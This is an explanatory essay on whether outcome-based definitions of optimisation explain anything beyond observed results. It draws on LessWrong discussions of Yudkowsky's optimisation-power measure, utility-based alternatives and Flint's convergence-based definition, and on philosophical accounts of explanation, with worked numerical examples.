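# Do outcome-based definitions of optimisation explain anything beyond the observed results?

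## What is an optimisation process, and what would count as explaining one?

Optimisation, in mathematics and engineering, means choosing the best option from a set by some stated measure. A shipping firm picks the route that burns the least fuel, and a statistician picks the line that lies closest to the data. Biologists, economists and computer scientists also use the word for processes that nobody designed to choose anything. They describe natural selection as optimising organisms for reproduction, and markets as optimising the use of resources. In this wider sense, an optimisation process is one that people credit with moving some part of the world towards states that rank high on an ordering. People disagree about what else a process must do to count as one.

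Outcome-based definitions count a system as an optimiser because of the states it reaches, or would reach, regardless of what produces them. Mechanism-based definitions require particular internal workings, such as a search over options scored by a stored objective. The standing objection to outcome-based definitions is that an objective inferred from the results can only restate them. Whether that objection is fair depends on what one expects an explanation to do.

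### Problem, algorithm and process

An optimisation problem is a mathematical object that doesn't change over time. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write it as minimising f₀(x) subject to constraints, where x is the thing to choose and f₀ is the objective function, which gives each option a score. Whether the problem has a solution doesn't depend on anyone looking for one.

*The ground of optimization*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, works through a search for the square root of two in code. The state space (the set of states the system could be in) consists of the numbers a computer can hold. A suitable objective function is f(x) = (x² − 2)², where lower scores are better. The square root of two scores 0, while 1.4 scores 0.0016, 1.5 scores 0.0625 and 1 scores 1. A preference ordering keeps only the ranking, 1.4 above 1.5 above 1, and not the differences between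 scores. Many objective functions share the same ordering. For example, |x² − 2| gives 1.4, 1.5 and 1 scores of 0.04, 0.25 and 1, and it ranks every number as f does.

An algorithm is a recipe for finding the solution, or something near it. The essay uses gradient descent: start from a guess, compute the slope of the objective there, take a small step downhill, and repeat. At x = 1 the slope, 4x(x² − 2), is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. The guesses settle at about 1.41421. (A start at −1 ends at the negative root, which scores equally well, and a start at exactly 0 goes nowhere, because the slope there is zero.)

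Running the program is also a physical process, in which charges shift in a chip until a register holds 1.41421. We know what this machine optimises because the programmer wrote down the objective before the run. A marble placed in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Height would work well as its objective function, but nobody posed a problem and no algorithm ran, so height is an objective that the observer added after watching marbles.

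Boyd and Vandenberghe describe the ordinary use of optimisation as saying what you want and letting an algorithm find it. They also list "optimization-based models", in which a scientist treats something as if it were solving an optimisation problem. For example, a person is modelled as maximising expected utility, an organism as maximising reproductive success, the reactions in a cell as maximising growth, and the currents in a circuit as minimising power. They call all of these except the circuit model very crude, but say that such models often work very well. The models' success doesn't show whether anything inside the person or the cell corresponds to the problem the scientist wrote down. According to the web page *Optimizer*, most definitions also allow a system to undergo optimisation without containing any "thing" that optimises it.

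LessWrong's wiki entry *Optimization* includes both an outcome and a mechanism in its technical definition. Under that definition, a process optimises when it brings about particular states that nobody would have expected (the outcome) by searching a large range of possibilities (the mechanism). The entry's example is natural selection. A reader who accepts the definition because of the outcomes also assumes that a search took place, without checking for one.

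### An objective supplied afterwards

In 2011 a LessWrong user started a thread titled *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* [sic]. The user assumed that human intelligence and evolution were optimisation processes and asked whether markets were too. One commenter said yes, because a market as a whole produces "highly nonrandom outcomes". Another found the question strange, since people designed markets to optimise the distribution of resources. Tim Tyler said the whole world was an optimisation process, including water flowing downhill, which he said optimises entropy.

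A commenter called "shadow" objected that in a real optimisation problem, one starts with an objective and constraints and works out the solution, whereas Tyler had observed a phenomenon and then supplied an objective function as its theory. Shadow's example was the global economy. World production is rising in real terms, but a quantity can rise without anything optimising it. Shadow called the idea that the economy is a process for optimising output "just a candidate story, not fact".

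A more extreme example strengthens shadow's objection. Take whatever state a process ended in, and define an objective that scores that state 1 and every other state 0. The process has maximised this objective perfectly, and an observer can define such an objective for any process that stops. A dropped plate, for example, would count as optimising for the exact pattern of its shards. An outcome-based definition therefore excludes nothing if the observer can choose any objective after seeing the result. World output is a less contrived objective, but the observer has the same freedom in choosing it. A growing population could raise output with nothing optimising it, and an economy that maximised employment or energy use might well produce a similar output curve.

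Shadow also made a weaker argument, that a good optimiser would not be as wasteful as forests that burn or financial systems that collapse. Tyler answered that physical constraints hold such processes back, and that they can get stuck at local maxima, which are better than everything nearby but worse than some point further away. Tyler is right that an optimiser need not reach the optimum. But if someone can explain away any poor result by adding another constraint, then no result can support the claim that a system is optimising. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026), a paper on biological systems, sets a stricter standard. Under it, "biological systems maximize X" can serve as a principle only if X is mathematically precise and there is a theory of the constraints that stop X from growing without limit. If a theorist specifies both before looking at the data, the data can contradict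 the claim.

Another commenter in the markets thread rejected Tyler's water example but conceded most of shadow's point. The commenter said water lacks "retargetability", since one can hardly give it a different "downhill". Biologists measure fitness by counting surviving offspring, and economists infer a "revealed preference" from what people choose, so both derive the objective from the behaviour it has to explain. The commenter thought one could avoid the tautology by using the record of earlier generations to predict the present one. The commenter admitted that, by shadow's standard, rational choice theory explains only the consistency of behaviour over time, and so considered the critique correct but "not crippling".

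A forecast that things will go on as before is a real forecast and can fail, but most people would have made it without the word "optimisation". The defence therefore needs cases in which the inferred objective gives a better forecast than "the same again", and the thread contains no detailed example.

In June 2026, a reader of LessWrong's posts on AI control asked *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* The reader wanted to know whether there was an accepted threshold or whether it depended on the observer. A respondent called this an open research question and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a thing is more like an optimiser the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting conditions and despite obstacles. By that rule, the Go program AlphaGo, which always plays to win, ranks above a raw language model, whose behaviour changes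 radically with the prompt. The reader came to see this as a question of degree.

### Opium and its power to cause sleep

Philosophers have an older comparison for explanations of this kind. Elanor Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, takes it from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where doctors examining a student ask why opium makes people sleep. He answers in mock Latin that it has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors admit him to the profession. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012) adds two examples that Pascal mocked, the opening virtue of the key and the pulling virtue of the hook. According to that paper, all three answers explain nothing because they describe a power only by its result.

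The blog post *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gives the usual diagnosis, that the student has replaced a predicate ("puts people to sleep") with an abstract noun ("dormitive virtue") without changing the thought. Peirce reports this as something everyone knows, and says that he too believed it for a time.

Taylor finds several complaints in the joke. Two are that the answer is circular if the virtue is only the regular pattern of people falling asleep, and mysterious if it is a hidden entity behind that pattern. Another is that the answer lacks causal detail. Taylor quotes Jennifer McKitrick on what a better answer looks like: opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which bind to opiate receptors in the brain.

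"World output rises because the economy optimises output" has much the same form as the student's answer, but the student's answer does have some content. It points to the opium, as Taylor notes, rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. It would have been false if the patients had dozed off because of the dim room or the doctor's voice. A comparative version sounds better still: Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, with its dormitive virtue, and Sarah had not. Since the virtue belongs to opium in general, a listener can also expect the next dose to work. The answer leaves out which ingredient matters, what would block it, and how to keep the pain relief without the sleep.

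On an equally charitable reading, the claim about the economy is that growth comes from how the economy works, rather than from a run of luck or a rising population. This goes beyond what the growth curve shows, and it too could be false. But evidence for it is harder to find, because doctors have seen many patients with and without opium, while there is only one world economy and nobody has observed it without the supposed optimising.

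### Four things an explanation may supply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, a field guide's description of a bird, however accurate, would not count as an explanation under any of the main theories of explanation. The theories differ on what the description lacks. So it makes sense to distinguish several things that might count as an explanation: a shorter description of the data, a prediction of held-out data, an account of what an intervention would change, and an account of the mechanism.

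The first test of an explanation is whether it is shorter than the record of what it explains. If a shopper chooses between every pair out of ten kinds of fruit, a bare list of the 45 choices takes 45 bits, one for each. If the choices are consistent, a single ranking of the ten fruits reproduces the whole list, and picking out one ranking from the 3,628,800 possible ones takes about 22 bits, roughly half as many. If the shopper takes apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples, no ranking fits all three choices, and recording each exception reduces the saving. Boyd and Vandenberghe similarly describe model-fitting as minimising the error on observed data plus a penalty for complexity. Such a penalty counts against explaining the dropped plate by an objective that singles out its exact pattern of shards, because that objective takes as long to write down as the pattern does.

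A held-out prediction concerns cases that weren't used to fix the objective. For example, we could infer the shopper's ranking from thirty of their choices and use it to predict the other fifteen. If the shopper chose apples over pears and pears over plums, the ranking predicts apples over plums, which could turn out to be wrong. The shadow objection is right that an objective that passes this test was derived from the phenomenon, but the objective has also correctly predicted something new about it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle up wouldn't prevent one, so prediction still falls short of what many people want from an explanation.

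James Woodward (1997) built an account of explanation on that difference. He holds that an explanation must show why the outcome was to be expected and also answer "what if things had been different" questions, which ask how the outcome would have changed under other conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or the probability of its values. An intervention is a clean experimental manipulation that alters C and affects E, if at all, only through C. A randomised experiment is the model case. To explain why E has the value it has, one needs a true causal generalisation E = f(C) and the actual value of C, which together give the value of E. The generalisation must also give the values E would have taken had C been different.

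The electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire has strength λ/(2πε₀r) at distance r, where λ is the charge per unit of length and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. Painting the wire doesn't change the field, so colour has no place in the explanation. A generalisation can explain without being a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ according to Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U stands for unknown errors. The formula explains something if, for some changes in water and fertiliser, it gives roughly the right change in height. Generalisations differ in their invariance, the range of interventions over which they hold. Hooke's law, which makes a spring's pull proportional to its extension, fails when the spring is stretched too far.

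Intervening on a program can reveal which lines affect its result, even when no number of undisturbed runs would. On each pass, the square-root program in *The ground of optimization* computes the objective on one line and the slope on the next, but uses only the slope in the update. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the line labelled "objective" therefore leaves the final result at 1.41421, while the same change in the slope line moves it to about 1.73205, the square root of three.

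An inferred objective can pass this test only if it corresponds to something other than the result that could be changed. If "the economy's objective" is another name for the rising curve, the only way to change the objective is to change the curve, so it is pointless to ask how changing the objective would affect the curve.

Some critics of Woodward's account ask what makes its what-if claims true. Interventionists mostly reply that a deeper, ordinary scientific explanation is enough, as when Newtonian gravity explains why a bottle would fall if someone let go of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Franklin-Hall and Weslake worry that the account always favours the most detailed description, since that one answers the most questions. This would be a problem for outcome-based definitions, whose appeal is that they leave out the detail.

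Finally, the mechanism consists of the parts, their organisation and the steps by which they produce the effect. We can know what an intervention does without knowing the mechanism. For example, a randomised trial may establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how. Philosophers disagree over how much detail a mechanism needs. Carl Craver regards even the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but didn't explain how they do so at the molecular level. Others reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

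A definition of optimisation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, as the student's answer about opium does. That answer supports a modest prediction about the next dose and a crude claim about intervention (withholding the opium keeps the patient awake), but it gives no mechanism. Conversely, a complete wiring diagram of the computer that found the square root of two would show the whole mechanism, but an engineer might study it for a week before noticing that the machine computes a square root.

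## Can optimisation be measured by how improbable the result is?

Anyone can invent an objective that fits a result, so it might help to ask how likely a result at least that good would have been by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, proposed a measure based on this probability in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), having sketched it six weeks earlier in a post called *Optimization*. The measure requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a way of counting them.

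### Counting what would have been as good

Suppose a traveller can eat at any of eight restaurants and ends up in the second best. Only that restaurant and the best one are at least as good as the result, which is 1/4 of the options. Yudkowsky's "optimization power" is the negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction, so the result scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The best restaurant would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since all eight are at least as good as the worst.

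Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that would have done as well, so a score of 20 bits means that only about one in a million would have. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A Toyota Corolla contains about 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways of arranging them would make a car. Yudkowsky points out that a Corolla isn't the best possible car, because some arrangements would be faster or safer. It still scores very high because so few arrangements are as good.

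Counting treats the eight restaurants as equally likely. When they aren't, one adds up probabilities instead:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the default distribution, the probabilities the outcomes would have with no optimisation. Suppose the two best restaurants are on the main square, where half of all visitors eat without thinking about it. Eating at the second best now counts as −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit of optimisation. If both restaurants are instead in back streets where only one visitor in 32 ends up by chance, it counts as 5 bits, although the traveller eats the same dinner in every case.

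### Surprise as evidence

Yudkowsky interprets the score as a measure of how surprising a result this good would be if no optimisation process were present. He says this "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, so that a high score is strong evidence of an optimiser.

This measure takes the preference ordering as given. Whatever sequence thirty coin flips produce, an ordering that ranks it first gives it 30 bits of optimisation, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a billion. Yudkowsky raises this case himself and answers that a supposed goal must improve predictions enough to justify the information needed to state it.

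A commenter on the post found a flaw that remains even if someone fixes the ordering in advance. The commenter compared Yudkowsky's score to a p-value, which is the probability, if there is no real effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The score is a p-value on a logarithmic scale, with "better" in place of "more extreme". Bayesian updating instead needs the probability of the actual result if there is an optimiser, divided by its probability if there isn't.

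An improbable result isn't always evidence of an optimiser, and can even be evidence against one. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a result of 10 bits. Without an optimiser, the chance of doing so well was only one in 1,024, but an optimiser would have done far better, so the result is evidence against one. Lotteries are a less artificial example. If someone who wants to be rich wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million, the result is worth about 23 bits. But people who work hard at getting rich win no more often per ticket than anyone else, so the win is no evidence of skill.

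The commenter allowed that the score works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. For example, suppose an optimiser has a 1/100 chance of landing in each one-bit band from 0 to 100. Without an optimiser, and with finely graded outcomes, the chance of landing between 10 and 11 bits is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048. A result in that band is therefore about 20 times as likely with an optimiser as without, and each further bit doubles the ratio. Between 3 and 4 bits, however, the ratio is 0.16, which is evidence against an optimiser.

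*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that the measure only applies general Bayesian inference to the vague idea of an optimisation process. This slightly overstates what the measure provides. It describes how improbable the result would be without an optimiser, but inferring an optimiser also requires saying what optimisers would be expected to achieve.

### From an ordering to utilities

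An ordering also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The LessWrong user mattmacdermott (2023) raises this problem in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If three outcomes are equally likely, the second best scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. It scores the same whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst, although the former case seems a greater achievement.

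A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the sizes of the differences count. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone whose choices between gambles meet some weak conditions of rationality acts as if maximising the expected value of such a function. But the choices don't determine the function's zero point or unit. If u fits them, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A measure of optimisation that changed when someone doubled all the utilities would therefore partly measure the choice of unit.

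mattmacdermott tried to repair Yudkowsky's measure by replacing shares of probability with shares of expected utility. The outcomes that match or beat x contribute some share of the expected utility under the default distribution, and the score is the negative logarithm of that share, with utility counted upwards from the worst outcome, w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes y ]

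Subtracting u(w) cancels the choice of zero, and the division cancels the unit, but the score now depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome can't happen. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 10, 9 and 0. The best outcome scores −log₂(10/19), or about 0.93 bits. If we add a catastrophe with a utility of minus one million and a probability of zero, the original three become almost equally valuable relative to the new worst outcome. The score of the best outcome rises to 1.58 bits, which is what the ordering alone would have given it, so the information that the utilities were supposed to add is lost.

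The post claims that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. It can't, though the post is right that the formula is fragile. The formula also fails on the example that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the second best of three outcomes always scores zero, however good it is. One commenter suggested measuring from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. If that means the default expected utility, the gains and losses relative to it cancel, so the formula divides by zero.

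*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also examines an equivalence found by John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, which seems to give utility a natural unit. It starts by turning utilities into probabilities:

q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y), summing over all outcomes y

Outcomes can be recorded in a code designed for q, which gives likely outcomes short descriptions and uses −log₂ q(x) bits for outcome x. If action a produces outcomes with distribution p_a, the average length of the record is the cross-entropy H(p_a, q). Since −log₂ q(x) equals a constant minus u(x), the expected utility of an action equals a constant minus the cross-entropy. The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the one whose outcomes take the fewest bits to record on average.

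The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't supply a unit. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and moving from the middle outcome to the best saves one bit. Multiplying the utilities by ten leaves every preference between gambles unchanged, but the same move then saves ten bits, so the bits only measure utility on whatever scale was chosen.

### Six requirements

In August 2023, mattmacdermott and a collaborator followed up with formal requirements for a measure that compares the distribution an action produces with the default distribution. The measure should vary continuously and stay the same when the utilities are rescaled or shifted. It should be zero when expected utility stays the same, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. The score for tossing a weighted coin between two actions should be the weighted average of their scores.

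Yudkowsky's measure meets three of these six requirements. It isn't continuous, because a tiny rise in one outcome's utility can lift it past another and make the score jump. It can also give the worse action a higher score. Suppose three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with even chances of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average. Finally, doing nothing doesn't score zero, since a traveller who picks one of the eight restaurants at random scores 1.09 bits on average.

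The follow-up's main result is that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is the expected value of the utility function itself, with zero set at the default expected utility and some rule for fixing the unit. For instance, one could divide the gain in expected utility by the utility gap between two reference outcomes. The requirements are therefore consistent with one another, but they conflict with a further, informal wish that the measure be interesting and offer something that expected utility doesn't. The follow-up calls the theorem only moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet both the requirements and this wish, since a subtler rule for the unit might still be useful.

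They also reported a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant that drops the averaging requirement. It scores an action by the smallest change to the default distribution that would make expected utility as high as the action does, so changes that don't help raise expected utility add nothing to the score. They measured the size of the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions. Raising the chance of the better of two outcomes from 50% to 75% then scores about 0.21 bits. As they wrote the formula, though, raising it to 100% scores infinitely many bits, so a process that always succeeds scores infinitely higher than one that almost always does.

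Alex Altair, who had been working on a theory of optimisation for LessWrong, thought it was a mistake to look for a utility-based measure. In his example, five states are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent choosing between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E, must know how much better E is than D. Gradient descent just goes downhill, and in natural selection some mutants die. Neither process chooses between gambles, so Altair reserves utilities for agents and uses only the ordering to measure optimisation. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Yudkowsky's measure fails requirements about expected utility. But the measure then can't distinguish an outcome barely better than the worst from one almost as good as the best, if both have the same rank.

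*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which applies to a policy (a rule for acting in each situation) rather than to a single result. The paper proves that rescaling the utilities leaves the measure unchanged, and that the measure is zero for variables the system can't influence. It also notes that any behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function made to fit it. To avoid this problem, the analyst can measure goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as the states of its surroundings. The paper reports only small-scale experiments.

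### How the result came about

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to measuring optimisation power by the size of the target. In the comments on *Optimization*, he wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if, for instance, the whole space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if nothing nearby indicates where it is. Phil Goetz added an example in which one can enlarge the space at will without making the problem harder. In a whole-number version of his example, a program prints the smallest number available, which is always 0. The program scores about 10 bits if it could have printed any number up to 999, and about 20 bits if the limit was 999,999.

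Yudkowsky replied that how difficult a problem feels is different from how much optimisation goes into solving it. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once and could then win games by pressing a button, but on his account Deep Blue still had to optimise in each game. He also distinguished optimisation from intelligence, which he would measure by dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used. Tim Tyler complained that without such a correction, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) replied that the measure already includes time and memory implicitly, because a machine that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing and so gets a low score.

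That answers Tyler, at least for a machine with a deadline, but not Legg, who pointed out that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can score very highly without being anything one would call a powerful mind. We can't infer from the number-printing program's 20 bits how it would do on any other problem, or even that it could do anything except print 0.

### What the observer knows

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to measuring optimisation by surprise. A programmer who writes a search algorithm knows where it will end up, so the result doesn't surprise them, but it would be odd if this knowledge made the result less optimised. Altair replied that the relevant surprise is that of someone who assumes there is no optimiser, since anyone who takes the optimiser into account will expect it to optimise.

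Another commenter gave the example of a robot that tidies rooms. If a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Someone who has watched the robot succeed a hundred times should still give it 11 bits, because its reliability doesn't affect the calculation. The score is higher when the observer is more certain that the room would otherwise have stayed messy.

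A critic answered that only one course of events actually happens. An observer with complete information would know that the robot was going to clean the room, and would have no other possibility to compare this with. The defender responded by replacing the imagined alternative with a controlled experiment, in which the observer sets up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and records what happens.

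This is a good answer because it makes the score a claim about what would change if someone took the robot away, which a record of tidy rooms can't show by itself. But it limits the measure to cases where the experiment is possible. Even for the robot, distinguishing odds of 1 in 2,048 from 1 in 4,096 would take thousands of trials without it. Nobody can run the comparison at full scale for natural selection or the world economy, so the default distribution has to come from a theory of what would have happened instead.

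### Choosing the default

One critic in the thread thought that working out the default distribution was "the entire problem, basically". To say that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert than in Berkeley, we must already know a good deal about what makes tacos easy or hard to get, and once we know that, taking a logarithm adds little. Counting all possibilities equally does not avoid this problem. Another commenter imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. If the ordering ranks the first outcome highest, any process gets an enormous score as long as the laws of physics hold.

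Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes a case in which two observers assign different scores without either making a mistake. Space probes land on a planet hidden by fog, and most roll to the bottoms of its craters. An observer who knows only that the planet is roughly round finds this surprising, while one who knows about the craters expects it. If the crater floors are the lowest thousandth of the surface, the first observer gives a probe that comes to rest there about 10 bits, and the second gives it almost none.

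Altair considers several defaults for a rocket that carries samples from this planet back to Earth. One could treat as equally likely every position in the space containing both planets, every outcome that releases the same energy from the fuel, or every orbit of that energy that passes through the launch site. He accepts that there isn't always an objective choice, and says it depends on what one wants to measure against. This is reasonable, but it means that a number of bits has no definite meaning until someone states the default, and that a rocket and a crater can't be ranked by scores that rest on different defaults.

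### A measure or a definition

Baker also complained that surprise was the wrong kind of thing to base a definition on. He compared it to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that Yudkowsky had offered a measure of optimisation, not a definition. Length similarly measures how much of an object there is, but we don't define an object as a thing with length. Altair defines optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's bits measure how far it has moved. Another critic still saw a difference, because length seems to belong to the object, while the bits seem to depend on the observer's beliefs.

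Altair's reply removes the definition's dependence on the default distribution, but the definition still needs an ordering, and it is very broad. A reader of the draft suspected that a solar flare would count as optimisation, and Altair thought it probably would, since he counts balls that roll into basins. He also acknowledged that if the ordering were made to fit the path a system followed, anything would count, even the dropped plate, but he considered this a solved problem and dealt with it in another draft.

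To measure change over time, Altair subtracts the bits of the starting state from those of the final state. Moving from the 50th percentile of the default distribution (1 bit) to the 75th (2 bits) counts as 1 bit of optimisation. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks can't be added up over a period. One can only pick a single state from the period, such as the worst or the median, and which one to pick is another free choice. Altair's differences can be added, but the total depends only on the first and last states. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter starts and finishes in the same state, so it scores zero unless the observer shifts the default distribution towards colder temperatures as the weather cools.

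## Does steady convergence on a target say more than the result does?

If someone opens a window in a room that a thermostat keeps at 20 degrees all winter, the heating comes on and brings the temperature back. The temperatures at the start and end of winter don't reveal this ability. Alex Flint based a definition of optimisation on this kind of recovery in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small target set of states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. Yudkowsky measured how improbable the final state was, whereas Flint's definition depends on what would have happened from other starting points and after other disturbances.

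Flint applies the definition to whole systems, without assuming a separate part that does the optimising. One of his examples is a sealed chamber that holds builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder knocked down some walls at night, the builders would rebuild them the next day. The chamber therefore tends towards a state with a finished house, although it would never get there if the intruder harmed the builders.

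### Overwriting the guess

Flint begins with the square-root program, which on each pass replaces its current guess x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess with 3 while it is climbing from 1. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next guess is 2.916. The one after that is about 2.840, and the guesses keep falling until they reach 1.41421. Whatever caused the error, each pass close to the root removes about 1.6% of what remains, so the error halves roughly every 43 passes.

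Most programs can't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable in a web server halfway through a request, the server may well crash or send back the wrong page. Billiard balls don't recover either. Moving one a few inches while the others are rolling changes where they all stop. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit, so Flint excludes it too, even though it doesn't magnify the nudge as the billiard balls do.

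Whether the billiard table is an optimising system depends on the target, though. Flint has a particular arrangement of the balls in mind. If the target set is instead every state in which all the balls are still, friction will bring the table there from any start and after any nudge. These states are a tiny part of all possible combinations of positions and speeds, so the table is then an optimising system.

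Flint says that the program's basin contains every number the computer can represent, but it excludes −1, 0 and many large guesses, where the slope is so steep that the program overshoots. From 20, the next guess is −11.84, and the program then settles at −1.41421. From 25, the next three guesses are about −37, 170 and −19,500, and the program never settles. The same happens from any guess above about 22.4, because each guess then lands further from zero than the last.

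### Two programs with the same record

Flint's mistake about the basin shows that his definition makes claims that can turn out to be false. Nobody could have found this mistake by running the program only from 1, however many times they did so.

A second program could store the individual steps of that run (0.004 and so on) and add them in order to its own guess. If it also starts at 1, it produces an identical record of guesses. Any objective fitted to that record gives both programs the same score, and so does Yudkowsky's measure. But if someone adds 0.5 to each program's guess halfway through, the first still ends at 1.41421, while the second ends at 1.91421. Only the first is an optimising system with the square root of two as its target.

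Defining optimisation by steady convergence improves on reading an objective off the result. Someone who has seen the first program recover from 0.5 and from 3 can predict that it will recover from 2, a case they haven't observed. The dropped plate does not meet this definition, because its shards would have formed a different pattern if it had fallen an inch to the left.

The definition can also separate programs that do equally well at the same task. Some functions are simple enough for a program to find their lowest point by algebra. If someone corrupts a number partway through, the answer comes out wrong. This program would therefore count as less of an optimising system than one that finds the lowest point by gradually correcting a guess, even if it is faster and just as accurate. Recovering from interference and solving a problem well are different abilities, and people ordinarily use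 "optimisation" for both.

### A ball, a robot and a tree

Flint describes a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can undergo without being diverted, and how large those disturbances can be. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, and a push only delays it. But it will stop short if someone builds a wall across the slope or turns the ball into a cube.

The example could also include a robot that aims to get the ball to the bottom and can lift it over the wall. If nobody interferes, the ball reaches the bottom with or without the robot, so the final position doesn't show whether the robot matters. Flint regards optimisation as a matter of degree, and says the system with the robot optimises more strongly because it overcomes more kinds of obstacles.

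The robot also has new weaknesses. Cutting one wire or flipping one bit of its code might disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling. Comparing how robust two systems are therefore requires specifying which disturbances count, and perhaps how likely they are.

The choice of target also matters. In the LessWrong thread *Seq rerun aiming at the target*, one commenter said that it would be evidence that water is an optimisation process if it avoided local dips and steered itself to the lowest place on Earth. Another asked who had said this was the water's target. If the target is any dip, a puddle behind a ridge has already reached it, so the ridge isn't an obstacle.

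Flint's tree grows in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. It reaches full size whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, and if someone cuts it off at the base, it sprouts a new trunk. The branches never grow back in quite the same way, so the target set contains many possible arrangements of the full-grown tree.

In the robot example, the part that does the optimising is easy to distinguish from the ball it moves. Flint calls this duality, and says that a tree doesn't have it. The tree's DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and altering it in one cell hardly affects the tree, so it isn't a separate optimiser, though it may look like one. Natural selection shaped the tree's ancestors, but it doesn't make an individual tree grow.

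The web page *Optimizer* suggests that we might credit optimisation to part of a system if, of two states that differ only in that part, only one leads to optimisation. With a wall in the valley, the ball reaches the bottom only if the robot is working, so this test picks out the robot. The page adds that the test may not always be sufficient, because in some systems changing any single part might produce optimisation while changing several at once would not.

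### Changing the target

Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while it remains an optimising system. Changing a few memory registers could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, and flipping a sign in its code could make it put the ball at the highest point instead of the lowest. A change that small generally won't make a ball rolling on its own end up in a different place.

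Flint places the tree in between on retargetability, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. That is true of a grown tree, but a single mutation in the fertilised cell it grew from could have altered every leaf, so a tree's retargetability depends on when one intervenes.

The idea is older than Flint's essay. In the 2011 thread *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, the commenter who said that water lacks retargetability contrasted it with natural selection and human choice. A new environment changes which organisms are fit, so the population evolves in a new direction, and training can change a person's tastes. In both cases, the same mechanism keeps working, but toward a new objective. The commenter was willing to make an exception for iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath, since moving the magnets would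 change where the balls ended up.

Tim Tyler replied that one could use such a system to do gradient descent on any function of one or two variables. He also complained that the commenter had made up the requirement, and asked for a reference.

Tyler is right that people can retarget water. A farmer with a spade can send a stream into a different field. But the robot is still easier to retarget and can be sent to more places. The farmer has to dig the whole route and can only send the stream to lower ground, while the robot's programmer types in a new destination, which could be uphill, and the robot finds its own way there.

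*A new definition of optimizer* (2021) defines an optimiser partly by how short a description is needed to redirect it to other objectives. Let L(g) be the length of the shortest description, from scratch, of a system that does well on an objective g. Let L(g | S) be the length of the shortest description of a change that would make an existing system S do well on g. In the post's original version, S is an optimiser if it does unusually well on some objective and L(g | S) is much smaller than L(g) for a wide variety of other objectives. A person qualifies because a few words are enough to describe the same person obsessed with paperclips. A toaster's heating elements would be little help in making a machine that pursues paperclips, so a toaster doesn't qualify.

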